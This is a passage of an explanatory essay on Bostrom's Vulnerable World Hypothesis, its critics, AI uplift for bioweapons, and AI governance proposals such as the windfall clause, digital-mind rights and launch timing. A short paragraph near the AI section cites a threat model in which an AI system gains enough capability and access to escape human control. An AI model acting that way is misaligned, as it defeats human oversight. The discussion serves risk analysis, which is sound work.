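Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the Type-1 risk. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%. He doesn't give the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Nobody knows how many destroyers a future black ball would require, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people and the number required is between 1 and 1,000, a range of three orders of magnitude. Cutting the residual to 500 saves civilization only if the number required is between 500 and 1,000. That interval spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of the range. With a residual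 of a million people, the range is six orders of magnitude and the benefit falls to 5%. Bostrom also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and halving that number would cut the risk by about 8%.

All of this depends on the assumption of equal odds, which Bostrom offers only as a rough one. If most black balls required hundreds of separate attacks, shrinking the apocalyptic residual would help more. Motives also matter more for Type-2a vulnerabilities, where the actors may be a handful of states. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries with relations as good as those between Finland and Sweden.

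The remaining options are very effective policing, which could stop individuals from causing mass destruction in Type-1, and strong global governance, which could restrain states in Type-2a and stop them from free-riding on one another's efforts in Type-2b. Some Type-1 threats would need both, because a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone. Bostrom concedes that better domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

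Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom doesn't forecast a price, but he estimates that if it fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

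Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a surveillance system after a specific danger appeared. Governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet after decades of effort they had agreed to only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The system would therefore have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby.

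Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also argues that a careful system, started in a calm period, might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves many considerations out. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might never allow an alternative, but he doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, in proportion to the chance that it is true. He would start with partial measures, mostly in biotechnology, such as background checks for laboratory staff and better monitoring of disease outbreaks.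 If readers remember the paper as bolder than this, Bostrom is partly to blame, because he writes in the opening summary that a general defense against Type-1 black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

### Objections to the danger

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a November 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that he has not yet seen a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and did not find one. An index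 of the lethality of weapons rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar.

A flat trend doesn't refute the hypothesis, because in the easy-nukes world the data would also have looked reassuring until somebody discovered that glass and a battery could make a bomb. But if past data cannot count against the hypothesis, they cannot support it either. With a flat trend, there is less reason to expect a black ball soon, and so less reason to accept intrusive surveillance now.

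The forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only one such person if the technology is destructive enough.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme, unlikely scenarios can support either more governance or less, since permanent world tyranny is one of them, and it may be very hard to weigh one against another. He adds that existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly. Bostrom replies that he never claims to have done the weighing and that the drawbacks of strong government are already well known. Hanson answers that strong government may have new drawbacks in the future as well as new benefits, and that somebody should look for both. This criticism is fair, because anyone who looks only for unfamiliar reasons to expand state power will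 tend to find them.

David Manheim thinks the danger may be wider than Bostrom allows. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he argues that harmless inventions could accumulate until civilization is too complex to survive a shock. In his simplest model, a system fails if any of its components fails. If it has 100 independent components, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems are less fragile, but they also have hidden connections. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

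This ends in collapse only if people cannot go back to simpler systems, complexity grows faster than failures expose it, and failures spread or share a cause. Manheim admits these are assumptions. Computer networks are a counterexample, because their designers built them to tolerate faults. If he is right, neither a freedom tag nor a kinder population would help, because nobody in his scenario is trying to destroy anything. Global governance and slower technological development might still help. The cheaper remedy is to invest in spare capacity and backup systems, which companies tend to neglect because they don't bear the full cost when their failures bring down others.

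### Objections to the remedy

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Creeping surveillance could then create more of the people it is meant to catch, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers under the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The example is fictional, and Ćirković does not measure how common such radicalization is.

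Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that the effect may be small. If halving the residual removes only 5% or 10% of Type-1 risk, doubling it adds only about as much. A system that reliably stopped attacks would easily make up for that. The vicious circle is more worrying for a partly built system that is intrusive enough to make enemies but not reliable enough to stop them. Any real system would presumably spend years in that state.

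Ćirković would also rather look into the urn than draw from it blindly. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections so that researchers can see where the black balls are and avoid them. Bostrom already allows for some foresight, since differential technological development depends on it. But a good map of civilization-destroying technologies would itself be very dangerous. Bostrom similarly warns in a note that assessing risks can increase them by spreading hazardous information.

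Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would put the effort into defense. Fortune (2023) describes his essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. Unchained quotes him objecting to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". The High-tech Panopticon would be hard to run without such a group.

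Bostrom also wants more protective technology, but he and Buterin disagree about whether it could ever be enough. Better air filters and early detection might greatly reduce the harm from a pandemic. There is currently no prospect of comparable protection against a nuclear explosion, and Bostrom suspects there may never be any. Buterin's approach is clearly preferable wherever defense can succeed, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the people running a surveillance system, but it only postpones the problem where defense can't succeed.

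Bostrom has since distanced himself from the Panopticon. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he complains that people accuse him of advocating the freedom tag, when he chose the name to emphasize how Orwellian it was. He says he instinctively sides with the "punks" who defy the state, but is agnostic about what would make the future go best. He also thinks that current or very near-term AI could analyze what everybody writes and says, so part of the Panopticon is close to being practical.

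### Where AI fits

In the same interview, Bostrom guesses that a black ball, if there is one, would probably come from AI that falls short of superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, which was online by February 2026, he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable in this way.

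A design tool that anyone could use would be a Type-1 vulnerability. The best evidence so far on whether AI gives novices this kind of help comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

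This is less reassuring than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating this as a worst case.

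Participants also used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Wrong genetic sequences from the models were a common obstacle, and Hong and colleagues report that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. The trial is therefore a baseline for mid-2025 and cannot rule out a Type-1 danger now.

An average success rate is not quite the right measure for Type-1 vulnerabilities. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks without AI, which would be a lot of people if the residual numbers in the thousands. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Someone acting alone would not have these advantages. This makes a good case for the targeted controls on equipment and suppliers that Bostrom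 recommends as a start, and suggests that they matter more as AI gets better at supplying the knowledge.

Bostrom notes that many more people are willing to attack computers than would ever use a nuclear weapon, but each attack does far less damage. Open-weight models with strong hacking skills would therefore create a Type-1 vulnerability only if the attacks became damaging or numerous enough that their combined harm reached his threshold for civilizational devastation.

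Bostrom classes the kind of AI race in the 2013 model as Type-2a. Putting a freedom tag on every citizen would do little about it, because the danger comes from a few powerful organizations that everyone can already see. Agreements between those organizations or their governments would help more, as would less enmity between them.

A hidden flaw could cause a Type-0 disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to escape human control. Misalignment or a simple malfunction would then be enough to set off the catastrophe. Developers who act in good faith, cooperate fully and test carefully might still reach this state if their tests all miss the same flaw. More caution could help, but according to Bostrom, only if less cautious developers don't rush in behind the careful one.

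An accident of either type could look the same from the outside. The type depends on whether the developer would have launched the system without a rival. If Anthropic, whose policy ties its caution to its lead, launched a model in a close race that it would otherwise have held back, and the model caused a disaster, the accident would be Type-2a, like Castle Bravissimo.

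## Policy desiderata for superintelligent AI

The vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but Bostrom does not weigh it against other considerations. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives a broader list of what matters. It lists desiderata, which are properties that a good policy for superintelligence should have, other things equal.

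### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues ask how superintelligence should change people's political views, without trying to settle which views are right. For instance, people disagree about how much weight governments should give to economic equality. If X is the weight that some outlook gives to equality today, and Y stands for the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, the same outlook should then give equality the weight f_Y(X). A libertarian and a socialist start from different values of X, but the same function gives the direction in which each should move. This is like a vector field in mathematics, which attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political outlooks, and the arrows are the changes each outlook should make.

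In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount to X, so everyone should care more about equality. f could also change what equality means, if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others matter more. The method fails if every outlook shifts in its own way, because f is then only a lookup table with a separate entry for each ideology, and analysts have to go back to defending one ethical theory or working through many separately.

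A desideratum must also be universalizable, meaning that the advice must still be desirable when everybody follows it. Suppose superintelligence gave countries A and B more reason to attack each other. "Attack each other more" would not be a desideratum, because neither country would want both to do it. The same condition rules out "cut corners on safety", since no team in a race wants every team to do it, even though each is tempted to.

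### The twelve desiderata

| Group | Desideratum | What it asks for | Circumstance that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives, preferably soon enough to benefit people now alive | A very high ceiling on growth |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable control methods exist and developers use them | A real risk that AI causes destruction |
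| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Drastic measures come in time if nothing less would avert catastrophe | Possible failures of global coordination |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems adapt without chaos or conflict | The speed and size of the change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains | Risk externalities |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Values that are cheap to satisfy get the little they need | Enormous wealth |
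| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power are not needlessly concentrated or reshuffled | Reshuffling, with the winners still unknown |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Sentient digital minds do not suffer mistreatment | New minds whose interests are easy to overlook |
| Population | Population policy | Society coordinates the creation of new beings | Minds that copy themselves quickly |
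| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Decision-makers can handle unfamiliar questions | Novel, deep and technical problems |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act fast, or slow AI down | The pace of events |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit | AI that undermines existing principles |

Bostrom and colleagues say that their list is incomplete. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that readers cannot tell how much of what matters the list covers, or why it was worth drawing up so early. A reasonable answer to the second objection is that people can use the list to check concrete proposals. Several now exist, including some by Bostrom and colleagues.

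### A share for everyone at risk

A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. This is a risk externality, a risk that one party's activity imposes on others without their consent. Nobody could compensate her after a fatal disaster, so fairness requires that she get something if all goes well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest applying this principle to other dangerous activities too, but they caution that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits to others, could discourage useful work.

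They also give an argument for sharing the benefits widely that doesn't depend on fairness. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and each extra dollar matters less to most people than the one before, so most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of owning everything. The same goes for power, since most people would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. Like insurance, a sharing agreement is best made early, because a company that already has a commanding lead has much less reason to agree to one.

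*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract in which a company promises now to donate part of any future profits so large that only transformative AI could produce them. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

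O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.41 trillion in the second bracket, or $24 billion, and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or $464 billion. The total of $488 billion is nearly a tenth of its profits. If the company has a 1% chance of ever reaching this position, they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

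Shared among 7.6 billion people, $488 billion comes to about $64 each per year. That is a small payment to the girl in Azerbaijan for a risk to her life. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only willing companies and can send money across borders more easily than most taxes do. They also worry that companies would find ways around the clause.

The promise might also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds it to the 2013 race model. In a simplified case, two teams are at maximum enmity, meaning each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. Both pledge half of their winnings to causes that both value fully. The loser now gets 0.5 instead of 0, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and with public information the leader can be twice as careful for a given lead. If the teams place no value on the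 donations, the pledge changes nothing.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to share the gains. Under this plan, one or more companies with shareholders from all over the world build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Governments regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls the plan "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't have great conviction about it.

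The plan serves continuity best, because it relies on familiar property law and gives foreign elites a stake in the project instead of a reason to sabotage it. Bostrom also argues that the plan shares the benefits more widely than a nationalized American project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total inequality. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans.

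Someone who owns no shares and is not American would gain little under either figure. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy shares for them. People in poor countries could also benefit from taxes on the profits. Universal benefit would then depend on the generosity of others, which another desideratum covers.

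### Why a little generosity might be enough

Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity, means using at least a tiny fraction of a rich future's resources on values that need few resources to satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes. If a poor state gives 0.1% of its income to foreign aid, that is only slightly different from giving nothing, but if an extremely rich state does so, it might give everyone in the world an excellent life, and going up to 10% might add little.

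In such a world, maximizing average generosity is a mistake. If 0.1% were enough, a ruler certain to give away 0.1% would be a better choice than an even chance between one who gives 10% and one who gives nothing, even though the even chance averages 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the scale with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. This costs $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world GDP, GDP has to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times the 2017 figure at market exchange rates and roughly 50 times after adjusting for purchasing power. Six doublings multiply an economy by 64, so about six are enough. (In 2017, 5% of world GDP at market exchange rates would have given each person about $530.)

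World GDP per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about 210 years at that pace. Robin Hanson has estimated that an economy run by emulations of human brains could double every year or even every month. At those rates, the $40,000 income would be affordable within about six years or six months, respectively.

In the 2025 paper, Bostrom gives a more extreme example. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems. He then gives reasons for doubt. People might become less generous after such a transformation, and many want more than others have, which no amount of wealth can provide for everybody. The income example also assumes that the population stays at 7.6 billion, which might be its weakest assumption.

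### Minds that can be copied

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick and cheap to copy. If digital minds had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, their growing numbers could make claims on public money "effectively insatiable". If they had claims equal to those of humans and outnumbered them by a hundred to one, the $304 trillion would provide about $400 each. A human could not live well on that, though a digital mind might. Shulman and Bostrom add that a digital mind might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, which would strengthen its claim to them.

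Population policy is meant to deal with this before it happens. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it. Voting is harder. Imagine a country with a million human voters and one digital voter that doubles its numbers every day. After 20 days there are 1,048,576 copies, and they can outvote everyone else. The country has three choices:

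- It can deny some persons an equal vote.
- It can restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It can let political power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for copies.

One way to modify one-person-one-vote is to make votes hereditary, so that an original and its copies share a single vote. That removes the incentive to copy oneself for influence, but if there are a million copies, each has only about a millionth of a vote, even if its opinions now differ greatly from the original's. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also conclude that society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause.

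Mind crime is wrongdoing that takes place inside a computation, such as a program mistreating a sentient mind it contains. It might happen by accident, since training an AI can involve creating and discarding large numbers of agents. Bostrom and colleagues think people could easily overlook it. A digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress with, and it may be unclear what would count as harming it. Laws to protect software may also sound silly, as laws against animal cruelty once did. Cheap computing could multiply any harm enormously.

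Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give consent. They add that consent is not enough, because a developer could design a mind to agree to anything. They also want society to monitor privately owned computers that could house digital minds. A digital inspector could look inside, report whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. This is gentler than the freedom tag, but it extends surveillance to the inside of private machines. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes some of the proposals as too conservative and anthropomorphic, as though they adapted human rights to beings that human categories may not fit.

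Protecting digital minds can also conflict with AI safety. Developers may need to confine an AI that might be dangerous, which could wrong it if it has moral status. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AIs so that society can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed. They think it is unclear whether present AIs are conscious to any degree, so developers may have to decide whether to take such precautions before anyone knows if they are needed.

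### Stabilization, if necessary

The desideratum of conditional stabilization applies the argument of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to AI policy. If a failure of global coordination would lead to catastrophe unless drastic measures are taken, someone should take them in time. This may require an actor that can establish a singleton, run intensive global surveillance or suppress dangerous knowledge. Bostrom (2017) used the term "conditional stabilization" in slides that recommended openness for now. The slides also proposed that trusted leading groups prepare to coordinate or pool their research later, and to stop sharing algorithms.

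The word "conditional" makes this desideratum easier to accept than it should be. A policy satisfies an if-then requirement whenever the "if" part is false, so a world government that watched everyone for no good reason would satisfy this one. The desideratum penalizes only a failure to act. Other desiderata, such as continuity, have to account for the harm of a false alarm.

Somebody also has to judge whether the condition holds, probably in a hurry, and there may be little to restrain them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed. That project would then decide whether anyone else got power back.

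### Is the list neutral?

Bostrom and colleagues aim to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral and political views. Most of their desiderata have wide appeal individually, but they conflict with one another, and the list doesn't weight them. Faster progress can leave less time for safety work. A singleton established in an emergency would upset the balance of power that the continuity desideratum protects. Decisive government may require constitutional changes faster than people can debate and consent to them.

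The chapter describes a future in which human involvement in politics only makes decisions worse, and wanting to take part seems "quaint and perverse". Bostrom and colleagues do not predict this. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will give up less of it for speed than someone who cares only about results. Bostrom and colleagues also want stronger protection for consent if AI becomes able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. A person's agreement might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

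Continuity has a similar problem even on its own. If everyone's wealth were shuffled at random, the poor would gain on average and the rich would lose. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that people who favor redistribution for unselfish reasons would rather reduce inequality than have a few of the poor swap places with the rich. That may be true of philanthropists, but it gives a poor person no self-interested reason to oppose the shuffle.

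The conflict between speed and safety is the most serious, and Bostrom (2026) offers a way to quantify it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Compared with never launching, launching now raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

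Delaying the launch of superintelligence helps if it makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes roughly nine years to fall to that level.

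The same reasoning leads to a very different answer for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, but other existential risks do. If these risks total, say, 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%, which takes about 38 years. Both outlooks may give more weight to speed and to safety than they would for an ordinary technology, as the vector field method predicts, but this doesn't help a government decide whether to launch in year ten.

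Bostrom's more detailed models add temporal discounting, risk aversion and a varying pace of safety work. He expects safety work to progress fastest once developers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, although he notes that current leads are only a few months. Longer, compulsory pauses could drive development underground or leave behind a permanent apparatus of control. The paper sets aside digital minds with moral status, so mind crime prevention does not affect its conclusions.

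In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns in the preface to the online version that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom defends the person-affecting view as possibly one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where ethical theories bargain over what to do. Using such a parliament would first require deciding how many seats each theory gets, and the list of desiderata doesn't help with that.
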